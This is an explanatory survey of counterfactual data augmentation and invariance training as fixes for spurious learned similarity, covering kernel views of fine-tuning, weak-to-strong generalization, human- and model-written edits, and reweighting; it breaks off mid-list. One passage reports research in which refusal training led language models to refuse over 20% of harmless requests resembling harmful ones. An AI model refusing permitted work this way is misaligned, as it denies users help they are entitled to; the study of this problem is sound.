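# Counterfactual Data Augmentation and Invariance Training as Corrections to Learned Similarity

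## What learned similarity is and how it can be wrong

Counterfactual data augmentation and invariance training are two families of methods for making machine-learning models rely on the right properties of their inputs. A model trained on labelled examples extends those labels to new inputs by treating some inputs as alike. Sometimes it relies on the wrong similarity, as when a classifier of animal photographs distinguishes cows from camels by the grass or sand behind them. Counterfactual data augmentation adds examples in which a person or a program has changed one property and left the rest the same. Invariance training changes the training procedure so that the model's output, or the best classifier on its features, stays the same when an irrelevant property varies. Both methods require some way to decide which properties are irrelevant, and it is much less clear how they help a supervisor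 who cannot do so.

### Ordinary training and spurious features

Most models learn by empirical risk minimization (ERM). A developer collects n examples, each an input xᵢ with a label yᵢ, and picks a loss ℓ that measures how far the model's output f(xᵢ) lies from yᵢ. Training then adjusts the model's parameters θ, the numbers inside it, to make the average loss small:

minimize over θ: (1/n) Σ ℓ(f(xᵢ), yᵢ)

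The formula has no term for why an input has its label. Any property that predicts the label in the training data will lower the loss, including one that predicts it only through an accident of data collection.

A core feature determines the correct label wherever people will use the model. A spurious feature predicts the label in the training data but not reliably elsewhere. When a model classifies photographs of cows and camels, the animal is the core feature and the background is the spurious one. *Does Weak-to-strong Generalization Happen under Spurious Correlations?* (Liu, Dong and Lei, 2025) takes this example from older work. Its formal model gives the core feature many dimensions and the spurious feature few, on the grounds that the features that identify a cow are rich and hard to learn while a "typical background" is simple. In Waterbirds, a standard benchmark, the bird is the core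 feature and the background is again the spurious one. In the version used in *Shortcut Features as Top Eigenfunctions of NTK* (Lim, Kim and Moon, 2026), 95% of the training photographs of waterbirds have water behind the bird and 95% of those of landbirds have land, while the backgrounds in the test set are split evenly.

Research in this field often divides data into groups or environments. A group is the set of examples that share a label and a value of the spurious feature, so Waterbirds has four groups: waterbirds on water, waterbirds on land, landbirds on water, and landbirds on land. A model's worst-group accuracy, which is its accuracy on the group where it does worst, can be very low even when its average accuracy is high. An environment is a subset of the data, such as one hospital's scans, and the strength of the link between the spurious feature and the label differs between environments.

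### A thousand labelled answers

Suppose a developer wants a model that judges answers to questions, and has 1,000 answers labelled good or bad according to whether they are correct. Of these, 475 are correct and cite sources, 25 are correct but cite none, 25 are incorrect but cite sources, and 475 are incorrect and cite none. Correctness is the core feature, and citing sources is the spurious one.

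The rule "sourced means good" scores 95% on this data, with only 50 errors in a thousand answers. It misclassifies every correct unsourced answer and every incorrect sourced answer, so its worst-group accuracy is 0%. If sourcing and correctness are independent on harder questions, the rule scores 50% there, the same as chance.

The example is artificial, but people who judge answers do respond to citations. For *Search Arena*, Miroyan, Wu and colleagues (2025) collected about 12,000 votes from users comparing answers by search-equipped language models, and found that answers with more citations tended to win. In a subset of about 800 conversations, they checked whether each cited page supported the claim attached to it. Supporting and irrelevant citations had nearly the same coefficients in their model of the votes, 0.285 and 0.273. Miroyan and colleagues stress that these are correlations.

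Experts seem to behave differently. *On the Role of Citations in Preference Data* (Hou, Daumé and colleagues, 2026) analysed 12,249 comparisons of answers to scientific questions, judged by researchers who could open the sources. An increase of one standard deviation in the difference in citation counts lowered an answer's chance of winning by 3.5 percentage points, while the same increase in the diversity of sources raised it by 1.8. When language models acted as judges, diversity had a larger effect (5.2 to 7.5 points), and the effect of citation count differed between models. The crowd and the experts therefore look like two environments in the sense above, because the link between citation count and approval changes sign between them. A developer who trained on only one set of votes could not detect this from that set alone.

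### Similarity as the effect of a training step

In *Input Similarity from the Neural Network Perspective*, Charpiat, Girard and colleagues (2021) propose testing whether a model treats two inputs, x and x′, as alike by training it a little on x and measuring how much its output at x′ changes. This is a better test than comparing the model's outputs on the two inputs, which can be the same for unrelated reasons.

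The calculation is short. Write ∇f(x) for the gradient of the output at x, the list of numbers saying how much f(x) would change if each parameter changed slightly. A training step on x with learning rate η moves the parameters by −η ℓ′ ∇f(x), where ℓ′ is the slope of the loss with respect to the output. That move changes the output at x′ by approximately

Δf(x′) ≈ −η ℓ′ K(x, x′), where K(x, x′) = ∇f(x) · ∇f(x′)

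Learned similarity here means the kernel K, the inner product of the two gradients. If K is large and positive, training that raises the output at x also raises it at x′. If K is zero, training on x doesn't change the output at x′, and if K is negative, the output at x′ moves in the opposite direction. In the theory of very wide networks, K is called the neural tangent kernel.

Back to the answers. Code correctness as c = +1 or −1 and sourcing as s = +1 or −1, and let the model be a weighted sum of the two. Citations are easy to spot and correctness is not, so let sourcing reach the model amplified by a factor a = 2. The output is then f = w₁c + w₂(2s), its gradient is (c, 2s), and the kernel is

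K = cc′ + 4ss′

| Group | Number of answers | "Sourced means good" | K with a correct sourced answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct, sourced | 475 | right | +5 |
| Correct, unsourced | 25 | wrong | −3 |
| Incorrect, sourced | 25 | wrong | +3 |
| Incorrect, unsourced | 475 | right | −5 |

A training step that teaches the model to approve of one correct, sourced answer therefore also pushes it to approve of incorrect sourced answers (+3) and disapprove of correct unsourced ones (−3). This happens even though the label is correct, because the model's learned similarity gives more weight to sourcing than to correctness.

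With squared loss and weights that start at zero, the first training step adds up the updates from all 1,000 answers and sets w₁ and w₂ in the ratio 1 to 1.8. A correct unsourced answer then scores 1 − 3.6 = −2.6, and an incorrect sourced one scores +2.6. After one step, the model therefore rates an answer as good if it is sourced, whether or not it is correct.

With further training, this model recovers. Correctness fits all 1,000 labels exactly, so the loss keeps falling until w₂ reaches zero. But the model learns the combination of weights that sets correctness against sourcing about 31 times more slowly than the combination in which they agree, so a developer who stops early gets the bad rule. Hermann, Mobahi and colleagues (2023), in *On the Foundations of Shortcut Learning*, similarly prove that amplifying a feature does not bias a linear network towards it, but does bias a network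 with the ReLU nonlinearity, a standard component of modern models. In their experiments, an image classifier, ResNet-18, over-relied on a less predictive feature when that feature was four times as available, which in those images meant that it covered more pixels. The toy kernel thus understates the problem in realistic networks.

A second reason not to expect recovery is that the toy model measures correctness perfectly, and no real model does. If its measurement of c includes random noise with a standard deviation above roughly 0.46, even the fully trained linear model gives the average correct unsourced answer a negative score, whatever the value of a. Sourcing is then useful evidence on the training data, so ERM uses it. Lim and colleagues prove a more general version of this for linear networks trained on clustered data. These networks learn features tied to the larger clusters faster,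 and as long as the examples within clusters vary, those features also keep more influence after training ends. They also tested a pretrained ResNet-18 on Waterbirds and a set of celebrity faces, and found that the labelling the network had learned aligned better with the dominant directions of its kernel than the true labels did.

Language models show the same pattern. In *Discern Truth from Falsehood*, Lu, Xu and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned (further trained) three existing models on 20,000 ordinary instructions and 1,000 harmful requests paired with refusals. The models learned to refuse harmful requests, but they also refused more than 20% of harmless requests that looked harmful, such as "How to kill a python process". When the researchers approximated the kernel on small samples of prompts, they found high similarity between the harmful requests and their harmless look-alikes, and this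 similarity changed little during fine-tuning.

That stability affects whether more labels can correct a model's learned similarity. Malladi, Wettig and colleagues (2022), in *A Kernel-Based View of Language Model Fine-Tuning*, tested 14 language tasks and found that fine-tuning often follows the kernel account when the task is framed as filling in a missing word. *Learning Dynamics of Deep Learning* (2025) describes the kernel as relatively stable through training, and *Mining Useful General Data for Low-Resource Domain Adaptation* (2025) reports a cosine similarity above 0.99 between a language model's kernel at the start of fine-tuning and later on. Fine-tuning doesn't always follow the kernel account, which is a first-order approximation. To the extent that it does, a model's learned similarity comes mostly from its earlier training, and new labels change its predictions most on examples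 it already treats as similar to the labeled ones.

### How labels reach inputs that nobody labelled

Learned similarity can be wrong, but learning depends on it, and it can even correct bad labels. Charpiat and colleagues describe a network that learned to align satellite images with maps of buildings from badly aligned examples. Over three rounds of training and re-alignment, the median error fell from 18 pixels to 3.5 because the errors of similar examples averaged out.

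The benefit is of most interest when a student model learns from a less capable weak supervisor, a person or model whose labels are wrong or missing for some inputs. Coverage expansion occurs when the student performs correctly on inputs the weak supervisor did not label. *Theoretical Analysis of Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (Lang, Sontag and Vijayaraghavan, 2024) describes when this should happen.

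Lang and colleagues illustrate this with film reviews. The weak supervisor is a crude rule that labels a review positive if "incredible" occurs in it more often than "horrible", negative if "horrible" occurs more often, and otherwise gives no label. A student that only counts words could fit these labels from those two words alone, and would learn nothing about the remaining reviews. Lang and colleagues trained a simple classifier on top of SentenceBERT, a pretrained model that turns text into vectors reflecting its meaning. On reviews the rule had left unlabelled, the student's error in the worst of five runs was 16% for negative reviews and 29% for positive ones. The rule had mislabelled 11% and 33% of the reviews it covered.

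The explanation rests on neighbourhoods. Each input has a set of neighbours, for instance the paraphrases of a review, and the student should give most inputs the same label as their neighbours. The expansion condition then says, roughly, that any sizeable set of unlabelled inputs on which the student might be wrong must have neighbours making up a good share of the correctly labelled inputs of the same true class. In symbols, let B be the unlabelled inputs of a class, A the correctly labelled ones, and N(U) the neighbours of a set U. For every relevant U inside B with P(U | B) > q,

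P(N(U) | A) > c · P(U | B)

with c measuring how well sets expand. The argument from here is neat. If the student is wrong on U, and treats neighbours alike, it is also wrong on N(U). But N(U) contains many inputs with correct labels, so the student must disagree with its training labels there. A student that fits its training labels well therefore cannot be wrong on much of B. (The full theorem also asks for expansion towards the incorrectly labelled inputs, which tightens the bound.) Lang and colleagues could only search heuristically for the worst-expanding set, and their experiments are small, so the evidence that real data satisfy the condition is suggestive at best.

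The result depends on which answers count as neighbours. Suppose the 1,000 answers are labelled and the answers to the harder questions are not, and that two answers are neighbours when K is positive. Because sourcing dominates the kernel, K is positive exactly when both answers are sourced or both are unsourced. A correct, unsourced answer to a harder question therefore has 500 labelled neighbours, 475 of which are incorrect answers labelled "bad".

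The problem shows up as a low value of c. Correct unsourced answers make up 50% of the unlabelled correct answers, but their neighbours include only 25 of the 500 labelled correct ones, or 5%, so c is at most 0.05 / 0.5 = 0.1. When the weak labels are all correct and the student always agrees across neighbours, the bound on the student's error reduces to its rate of disagreement with the labels divided by c. The rule "sourced means good" disagrees with 5% of the labels on correct answers, so the bound permits an error of 0.05 / 0.1 = 50%, which is exactly the error the rule makes. If neighbours had shared correctness instead, c would have been close to 1 and the rule would have failed the requirement to treat neighbours alike.

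Real models can place inputs close together because they share an irrelevant feature. *Current Pathology Foundation Models are unrobust to Medical Center Differences* (2025) examined the 50 nearest neighbours of each image in models that represent tissue images. In every model but one, neighbours shared the image's medical centre more often than its cancer type. The paper measured distance between internal representations rather than similarity under the gradient kernel, but spreading a label to near neighbours would have the same problem.

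Shin, Cooper and Sala (2024), in *Weak-to-Strong Generalization Through the Data-Centric Lens*, build on Lang and colleagues and attribute the spread to "overlap" points, inputs that contain both an easy pattern the weak supervisor can use and a hard one that only the student can. The weak supervisor labels these inputs by the easy pattern, and the student learns the hard pattern from them. This is encouraging when both patterns are sound. When the easy pattern is spurious, the overlap points are the 475 correct sourced answers, and labels on those alone do not determine which property, correctness or sourcing, the student should carry over to harder questions. This assumes that the covered answers are labeled correctly. If the weak supervisor's labels themselves depend on sourcing, that adds a further problem.

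### Two places to intervene

One way to correct learned similarity is to change the data. If each of the 1,000 answers gets a twin with its sources added or removed and its label unchanged, all four groups have 500 members. The kernel stays the same, but the effects of sourcing on training now cancel, so the first training step already separates answers by correctness.

A correction can also leave the data alone and change the objective or the features. Counting each of the 50 exceptions nineteen times in the loss also balances the groups. Reducing the factor that multiplies the sourcing feature from 2 to 0.5 changes the kernel itself, to K = cc′ + 0.25ss′. A correct sourced answer is now similar to a correct unsourced one (+0.75) and dissimilar to an incorrect sourced one (−0.75).

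Lu and colleagues tried both kinds of correction with the same 250 harmless requests that look harmful. After ordinary refusal training, Qwen2.5-7B, one of their three models, answered 34% of the harmless requests in the OR-Bench test set. Adding the 250 requests to the training data raised this to 53%. Using them before refusal training, in a stage that pushed the model's internal features for harmful and harmless requests apart, raised it to 71%, with safety almost unchanged (94% against 95%) and small losses on some tests of general knowledge. Both methods required someone to write the 250 requests and certify that they were harmless.

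## Training on examples edited by people

An editor can break the link between a spurious feature and the label in two ways. One is to change the core feature and flip the label, for example by putting a mistake into a correct answer and relabelling it "bad". The other is to change the spurious feature and keep the label, for example by deleting an answer's citations. Both kinds of counterfactual edit should change as little else as possible.

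### Flipping the label and keeping it

Swapping gendered words is the simplest edit that keeps the label. *Learning the Difference that Makes a Difference with Counterfactually-Augmented Data* (Kaushik, Hovy and Lipton, 2019) describes earlier work in which a program replaced each gendered word with its counterpart, so that a sentence about a late doctor appears once with "he" and once with "she". The program didn't change names, so later researchers added a list of paired first names. A version for Spanish and Hebrew also had to correct the grammar around each changed noun. Kaushik and colleagues instead paid people to make edits that flip the label.

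On the thousand labelled answers, the choice makes no difference as long as every answer gets a twin:

| Group | Original answers | Twins from changing correctness | Twins from changing sourcing | Total either way |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct, sourced | 475 | 25 | 25 | 500 |
| Correct, unsourced | 25 | 475 | 475 | 500 |
| Incorrect, sourced | 25 | 475 | 475 | 500 |
| Incorrect, unsourced | 475 | 25 | 25 | 500 |

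The rule "sourced means good" is now correct for 1,000 of the 2,000 answers, so its accuracy falls from 95% to 50%. Label-flipped twins cancel the effect of sourcing on the first training step, just as twins that keep their labels do. If y = ±1 is the label, an answer and its flipped twin together contribute y(c, 2s) − y(−c, 2s) = (2yc, 0) to that step, so the weight on sourcing doesn't change.

The two kinds of edit have different effects when other features also correlate with the label. Suppose the good answers in the training data tend to be long. Editing an answer's citations leaves its length and label unchanged, so length still predicts the label. Editing its correctness flips the label but leaves length and sourcing unchanged, so neither feature predicts the label across the original and edited answers. The editor doesn't need to think about length for this to work. But every other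 feature the editor leaves unchanged also stops being predictive, and those features may include other evidence of correctness.

The two kinds of edit also require different knowledge. To flip a label, the editor must understand what makes an answer correct well enough to repair a wrong one. An edit that keeps the label requires knowing which feature is spurious and how to change it without affecting correctness, but not whether the answer is correct. A weak supervisor can therefore delete the citations from an answer they cannot judge. The edited copy keeps the original's label, including any mistake in it.

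### Film reviews and sentence pairs

Kaushik and colleagues sampled 2,500 film reviews, half positive and half negative, and gave each to two workers on Mechanical Turk, Amazon's marketplace for small paid tasks. They asked the workers to revise each review so that the opposite label applied, keep it coherent, and make no unnecessary changes. One worker made a negative review positive by replacing "worst" with "wildest" and raising the score from 3 stars to 8. The researchers read every revision, rejected about 2%, and kept one per review, which left 1,707 pairs for training and 488 for testing. Each revision took about five minutes and paid $0.65.

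The two editors of a review often changed different words. Of the positions that either editor changed, both changed an average of 25.5%, and only 16% in the longest reviews, so there are evidently many ways to flip a label.

The accuracies (in percent) compare a support vector machine (SVM), here a linear classifier that uses word frequencies, with BERT, a pretrained language model:

| Training data | SVM, original reviews | SVM, revised reviews | BERT, original reviews | BERT, revised reviews |
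|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,707 original | 80.0 | 51.0 | 87.4 | 82.2 |
| 1,707 revised | 58.3 | 91.2 | 80.4 | 90.8 |
| Both (3,414) | 83.7 | 87.3 | 88.5 | 95.1 |
| About 3,400 original | 85.1 | 54.3 | 90.2 | 86.1 |

The SVM trained only on original reviews gave "horror" a negative weight and "romantic" a positive one. Editors had no reason to change either word, so each occurs equally often under both labels in the combined data, and its weight shrinks.

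The revised test reviews came from the same editing process as the revised training reviews, so results on them overstate the method's benefit. Amazon reviews, Yelp reviews and tweets are a fairer test. On these, training on pairs beat training on the same number of original reviews in 14 of 15 comparisons across five models. BERT gained 3.6 to 5.1 percentage points.

The second task was natural language inference, in which a model reads a premise and a hypothesis and decides whether the premise entails the hypothesis, contradicts it or does neither. Workers took sentence pairs from SNLI, a large dataset built on descriptions of scenes, and rewrote either the premise or the hypothesis to fit each of the other two labels. Other workers checked the results. The revised pairs and about 1,670 originals made a training set of 8,300 pairs. BERT trained on this set scored 73.5% on original test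 pairs and 64.6% on pairs with a revised premise. When trained on 8,300 ordinary pairs instead, it scored 77.8% and 44.6%. With 500,000 ordinary pairs, it still scored only 54.3% on the pairs with a revised premise.

One reason is that the label in SNLI can often be predicted from the hypothesis alone. A classifier given only the hypothesis labeled 69% of the test pairs correctly, compared with 35% for always choosing the most common label. After training on the edited mixture, such a classifier got only 44% right, because the same hypothesis now appeared with different labels.

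### Why editing the core feature helps

A follow-up, Kaushik, Setlur and colleagues (2020), in *Explaining The Efficacy of Counterfactually Augmented Data*, offers a linear model of the effect. A hidden common cause z influences both a core feature x₁ and a spurious feature x₂, but only x₁ affects the label:

x₁ = bz + u₁,  x₂ = cz + u₂,  y = ax₁ + u_y

Here the u terms are independent noise. Ordinary least squares gives x₁ the weight a and x₂ the weight zero, so the model is safe as long as it measures x₁ perfectly. If the measurement of x₁ has extra noise with variance σ², the weights become

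β₁ = aD / (D + σ²V₂),  β₂ = abcσ²σ_z² / (D + σ²V₂)

where V₂ is the variance of x₂, σ_z² is the variance of z, and D is the determinant of the covariance matrix of x₁ and x₂ before the extra noise. Set a, b, c and the variances of z, u₁ and u₂ to 1, so that D = 3 and V₂ = 2. Without measurement noise the weights are 1 and 0. At σ² = 1 they are 0.6 and 0.2, and as the noise grows they approach 0 and 0.5. This is the same trouble that noise in the measurement of correctness caused in the running example.

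When an editor sets x₁ by hand, x₁ no longer depends on z, so x₂ no longer predicts the label and has zero weight, however noisy the measurement of x₁ is. Kaushik and colleagues also describe a reading that leads to the same conclusion, in which the label causes the text and the editor simulates the review that someone of the opposite opinion would have written.

The linear model suggests an experiment. If the words that people edit are core features, then replacing them with random words in the training data should push a model towards spurious features and hurt it most on text from elsewhere. Replacing the unedited words should do less harm elsewhere, and could even help. For models trained on the film reviews, the changes in accuracy, in percentage points, were:

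| Model | Words replaced | Film reviews | Yelp reviews |
|---|---|---|---|
| SVM | edited | about −11 | −28.7 |
| SVM | unedited | about −10 | +1.5 |
| BERT | edited | −18.4 | −31.4 |
| BERT | unedited | −16.1 | −13.6 |

The pattern is clear for the SVM. BERT's results fit only the weaker prediction, since noise in the unedited words still lowered its score on Yelp by 13.6 points. On natural language inference, noise in the words that people had marked as relevant also hurt performance far more, but the researchers had kept only pairs with at least ten such words, so this noise destroyed more of the text. Choosing the words by the model's own attention or gradients did not reproduce the pattern, which is some evidence that the editors contributed knowledge the model lacked.

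### Edited pairs against ordinary pairs

None of this shows that editing is a good use of an annotator's time. In *Counterfactually-Augmented SNLI Training Data Does Not Yield Better Generalization Than Unaugmented Data*, Huang, Liu and Bowman (2020) trained RoBERTa, a version of BERT with more pretraining, on each of three datasets: the 8,300 edited and original pairs, 8,300 ordinary SNLI pairs, and the 1,700 originals alone. They tested it on MNLI, a dataset for the same task with text from ten other sources.

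Training on the edited data worked better than training on the 1,700 originals, but no better than training on the same number of ordinary pairs. Huang and colleagues suspect that variety explains much of the gain over the originals. The edited set contained 42,500 distinct four-word sequences, compared with 21,500 in the originals. The ordinary set of equal size contained more, at 60,200, because an edited sentence mostly repeats its original.

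On one test, the model trained on edited data did worse than both of the others. The test adds "and false is not true" to every hypothesis, which introduces a negation without changing any label.

Editing might still be the better choice if it costs less than writing new questions. *More Bang for Your Buck* (2020) reports notable gains from edited yes/no questions when an edit costs 0.6 times as much as a new question. Huang and colleagues assume that an edit and a new question take about the same time, and on that assumption they see no obvious value in paying for edits as training data.

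### Edits to one core feature can hide the others

Data that cancels spurious features may generalize no better because the edits can also cancel useful features. *Overcoming Spurious Correlations in NLP* (He, 2022) gives an example that starts with two sentences, "The book is good" (positive) and "The movie is boring" (negative). Naive Bayes, a simple word-weighting model, gives "book" and "good" +1 each, and "movie" and "boring" −1 each. An editor then adds "The book is not good" (negative) and "The movie is fascinating" (positive). The weights on "book" and "movie" fall to zero, as they should, but so does the weight on "good", because the editor flipped the first sentence by inserting "not" and "good" now appears once under each label.

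Joshi and He (2022) prove a general version in *An Investigation of the (In)effectiveness of Counterfactually Augmented Data*. In their setup, the label y is +1 or −1, and each input has two core features and one spurious feature, which equal yμ₁, yμ₂ and yμ_s plus independent noise. The ideal edit moves both core features to the means of the opposite class. Least squares on the original and edited data together then recovers the model that ignores the spurious feature.

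Suppose editors change only the first core feature. In an answer, the first core feature might be the figures, the second the reasoning, and the spurious feature the citations. An edited example has label −y and a first feature with mean −yμ₁, while the other two features keep their means of yμ₂ and yμ_s. Averaged over originals and edits, the second feature's covariance with the label is ½μ₂ − ½μ₂ = 0, and the same holds for the spurious feature. The second feature's covariance with the first also cancels. Least squares therefore gives all the weight to the first feature and none to the other two, even though the second is a core feature. Joshi and He show that, with suitably scaled features, the resulting model is further from the ideal one than a model trained without edits whenever |μ₂| > |μ_s|.

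Training on incomplete edits can lower accuracy when the spurious feature is weak and raise it when the feature is strong. Suppose μ₁ = μ₂ = 1 and μ_s = 0.5, with noise of variance 1 in each feature, and the spurious feature has no link to the label in the test data. The model trained without edits gets 91% right, close to the ideal model's 92%, while the model trained on incomplete edits gets 84%. If instead μ_s = 2 and the link reverses at test time, the model trained without edits gets 21%, while the model trained on incomplete edits still gets 84%.

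Real edits behave in much the same way. Joshi and He sorted the natural language inference edits by type, such as inserting a phrase, replacing a word, or adding a negation, and trained RoBERTa on 700 originals and 700 edits of a single type. The model trained on insertions scored 79.3% on test pairs made by insertion, while a model trained on the same number of ordinary pairs scored 74.9%. On test pairs made by negation, the model trained on insertions scored 55.0% and the ordinary model scored 69.3%.

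With the total fixed at 1,400 examples, accuracy on MNLI rose as the researchers added more types of edit, and it exceeded the accuracy from ordinary SNLI data once every type was included. Edited pairs outperformed ordinary examples only in training sets smaller than about 2,000 examples, apparently because workers keep making the same few kinds of change while ordinary examples keep adding new ones. On MNLI, BERT scored about the same with edits as without them (60.2% against 59.7%), but RoBERTa scored nearly four points lower (70.1% against 73.8%). Current models have had far more pretraining than either, so the gains from 2019 are a poor guide to how edits would affect them.

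Fan, Chen and colleagues (2023) call this neglect of unedited core features "myopia" in *Unlock the Potential of Counterfactually-Augmented Data in Out-Of-Distribution Generalization*. They added two training constraints, one of them meant to find features that predict the label in both the original and the edited data. They report improvements of 1.0% to 5.9% outside the training distribution, which recovers part of the loss without any new edits.

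Edits can also strengthen the correlations they are meant to remove. In SNLI, 52% of the original pairs with a negation word in the hypothesis were contradictions. Including the edits raised the share to 66%, presumably because inserting "not" is an easy way to produce a contradiction. Among pairs whose hypothesis takes more than 90% of its words from the premise, the share of entailments rose from 66% to 77%. Joshi and He tested models on MNLI pairs that contain a negation but are not contradictions. Models trained on edits scored 55.7%, while models trained on the same number of ordinary pairs scored 63.3%. This agrees with Huang and colleagues' findings.

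Negation is a difficult case because it sometimes affects the label. "I don't love dogs" contradicts "I love dogs", but "I don't love cats" does not. He therefore separates spurious features that are irrelevant to the label, such as a director's name in a film review, from those that the model needs but cannot rely on alone. An editor who flips labels may not need to identify any spurious features, but must know the different ways a label can change and avoid using one of them too often.

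### What the model should be invariant to

For edits that keep the label, Veitch, D'Amour and colleagues (2021), in *Counterfactual Invariance to Spurious Correlations*, supply the definition. Let Z be the property that should not matter, and let X(z) be the input as it would have been if Z had taken the value z and everything else had stayed fixed. A model f is counterfactually invariant to Z if

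f(X(z)) = f(X(z′)) for all values z and z′

A language model can supply the edits after training. In *Counterfactual Test-Time Augmentation for Shortcut Removal in Language Models*, Matton, Picard and colleagues (2026) use a language model to rewrite each incoming text for every value of the spurious feature, then average the classifier's predictions over the versions. For example, a biography is rewritten with each gender's names and pronouns. If the edits are perfect and the weights in the average are fixed, the result cannot depend on which version arrived. The user needs no labels, but must know the spurious feature and its possible values.

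Without edits, nobody observes both X(z) and X(z′), so Veitch and colleagues derive conditions that a developer can check on ordinary data where Z is recorded. The right condition depends on whether the label causes the text or the text causes the label.

In the first case, where a reviewer's rating of a film and the film's genre both shape the review, the model's output should be independent of Z among examples with the same label, written f(X) ⊥ Z | Y. The thousand answers show why the label has to be held fixed. A perfect grader approves exactly the correct answers, and adding or deleting citations never changes whether it approves an answer. Yet it approves 95% of the sourced answers and 5% of the unsourced ones, because those are the proportions that are correct. A penalty that required equal approval rates would therefore penalize the perfect grader, even though it approves 100% of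 the correct answers in both groups.

The second case is different. Readers vote on whether a product review is helpful after reading it, so the text causes the label. Suppose half of all reviews are well written, whether they are favourable or not. Suppose also that the favourable ones are all about books, that book buyers mark every review helpful, and that other shoppers mark only the well-written ones. A grader that looks only at the writing approves half of each kind. Among the reviews marked helpful, however, it approves all of the unfavourable ones and half of the favourable ones. Holding the label fixed would now punish the right grader, and the correct condition is plain independence, f(X) ⊥ Z. (If the link between Z and the label is purely spurious and comes from how someone selected the data, with no common cause behind it, the condition with the label held fixed applies again.)

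Veitch and colleagues turned each condition into a penalty and trained BERT on Amazon reviews with each penalty. When the task was to predict a product's category, which influences the text, the wrong penalty made the model more sensitive to swaps between positive and negative adjectives than no penalty did. On MNLI, where annotators wrote sentences to fit a given label, only the penalty that held the label fixed improved worst-group accuracy. Even the right condition is necessary but not sufficient for counterfactual invariance, because it constrains averages over many texts, while invariance must hold for each text.

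Label-keeping edits enforce the definition directly, so the editor doesn't have to choose between the two conditions, but still has to make a causal judgement. For example, an enthusiastic reviewer may write a longer and more useful review, and an editor who removes the enthusiasm may also remove the usefulness. If so, the old helpfulness label is wrong for the new text.

### Editing compared with reweighting

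Feder, Wald and colleagues (2023) argue in *Data Augmentations for Improved (Large) Language Model Generalization* that edits can make better use of a limited sample than reweighting, which balances the groups without changing any text. With N training examples, their bound on the error from limited data shrinks roughly as √(d/N) for reweighting, where d measures how strongly the label and the spurious feature depend on each other. For edits, the bound has one term that shrinks roughly as √(1/N) and another for how far the edited texts differ from real ones.

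In the running example, reweighting counts each of the 50 exceptions 19 times. By the standard formula for effective sample size, the 1,000 answers are worth about 190 equally weighted ones, because the 50 exceptions carry half the total weight. Edited twins spread the same correction over all 1,000 answers. The twins bring in the editor's knowledge of what the spurious feature does to the text and, as Feder and colleagues stress, are not extra data in the usual sense.

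The main application is hospital notes. Certain patients go to certain caregivers, so a model may learn a caregiver's writing style instead of the patient's condition. Machine-made edits simulated the note another caregiver would have written. On notes from other hospitals, training with these edits raised precision by more than 7 percentage points and recall by more than 8 over ordinary training, and it also did better than reweighting. On restaurant reviews in which mentioning food was spuriously linked to the rating, accuracy was 64% with ordinary training, 68% with reweighting and 75% with edits. Simply prompting a language model for more examples gave 62%.

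If one caregiver mostly sees patients with high blood pressure, a naive imitation of that caregiver's style will insert high blood pressure into other patients' notes. To avoid this, Feder and colleagues match patients on medications and laboratory results, and assume that such records capture everything that influences both who writes a note and what it contains. The method therefore needs more information than reweighting, which needs only the label and the caregiver's identity.

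Imperfect edits can still help. In a simulation, Feder and colleagues corrupted the edits so that the spurious feature typically moved only a fifth of the way to its new value. Training on them still beat the alternatives when the correlation was strong. However, these edits left the core feature intact, and a careless rewrite of a medical note might damage it.

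## Edits written by models, for classifiers and reward models

Kaushik and colleagues paid workers $0.65 for each edit. Language models can now write the same kind of edit for far less, so the harder problem is checking whether an edit changed the true label or only a model's prediction.

### Generating edits and checking them

The simplest method is to give a language model a text and a target label in a single prompt, and ask it to edit the text to fit the label while changing as little as possible. Many of the resulting edits don't reach the target label. Wang, Wang and Feldhus (2026), in *Iterative Feedback-driven Counterfactual Example Refinement*, therefore use a loop called iFlip. The language model writes an edit, and a separate classifier, BERT, labels it. If BERT predicts the target label, the loop stops. Otherwise the language model tries again with feedback, which can be BERT's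 confidence, a list of the words that most influenced its prediction, or the language model's written critique of its own edit. With OLMo2-7B, a small open model, as the editor, the loop with written critiques changed BERT's prediction on 98% of film reviews, compared with 59% for a single prompt. For edits to SNLI premises, the figures were 64% and 31%.

Wang and colleagues then trained classifiers on the edits. The accuracies (in percent) on ordinary test data and on edits written by people were:

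| Training data | Film reviews, ordinary | Film reviews, human edits | SNLI premises, ordinary | SNLI premises, human edits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Originals only | 77.9 | 50.1 | 40.9 | 33.4 |
| With human edits | 92.7 | 91.3 | 42.3 | 50.9 |
| With iFlip edits (word-importance feedback) | 91.3 | 90.3 | 37.4 | 27.8 |
| With iFlip edits (written critiques) | 90.7 | 72.0 | 40.4 | 30.9 |

On film reviews, the best machine edits were almost as good as human ones. On SNLI premises, all six kinds of feedback produced edits that lowered both accuracies. The classifier trained on originals was already close to chance there (about 33% for three labels), so the losses started from a very weak baseline, but human edits helped the same classifier.

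A likely cause is that iFlip accepts an edit when BERT's prediction changes, whether or not the true label does. In *Parallel Universes, Parallel Languages*, Wang, Nguyen and colleagues (2026) attribute their own mixed results to this mismatch. They had three language models edit texts in six languages by finding the words that most influence the prediction and replacing them with words that point to the target label. Some edits were copies of the original, while others merely inserted a negation, contradicted themselves, or were in the wrong language.

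After training on edits in all six languages, a multilingual version of BERT improved at natural language inference in English, from 72.2% to as much as 74.6%. In Swahili it got worse with every editor, on both inference and topic classification. The largest loss came from topic edits by Gemma3-27B. These changed 87% of the classifier's predictions in Swahili, yet training on such edits lowered its accuracy from 78.8% to 70.7%. (The accuracies on this task are all multiples of 1/99, so the drop is about eight sentences.)

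In the example of the thousand labelled answers, the mismatch can strengthen the spurious feature. Suppose the classifier follows the rule "sourced means good". The smallest edit that changes its prediction is to add or delete citations, which doesn't change whether the answer is correct. If the developer labels every edited answer with the classifier's new prediction, the rule matches the labels of all 1,000 edited answers and of 1,950 of the 2,000 in total, or 97.5%. Correctness, which matched every original label, now matches only 1,050 of the 2,000.

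A stricter filter can catch some bad edits. *CoffeQA* (Kehelella and Dutta, 2026) uses a language model to rewrite a passage so that it supports a different answer to the same question. It keeps the edit only if a teacher model, already trained on the full dataset, gives the new answer and assigns it a much higher probability with the passage than with the question alone. Replacing half of a small training set with such edits raised a student model's average F1 score, a measure of word overlap with the right answer, from 66.4 to 69.3. The filter relies on the teacher to identify real changes, so it can still let through edits that mislead the teacher.

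### Counterfactual knowledge distillation

Edits that fool a classifier are useful if they go back into training with the right label. In the running example, the 1,000 edited answers are the twins needed to balance the four groups, provided each keeps its original label.

Bender, Delzer and colleagues (2025), in *Mitigating Clever Hans Strategies in Image Classifiers through Generating Counterexamples*, build a method for images on this idea, which they call counterfactual knowledge distillation. It starts from a trained classifier and repeats five steps:

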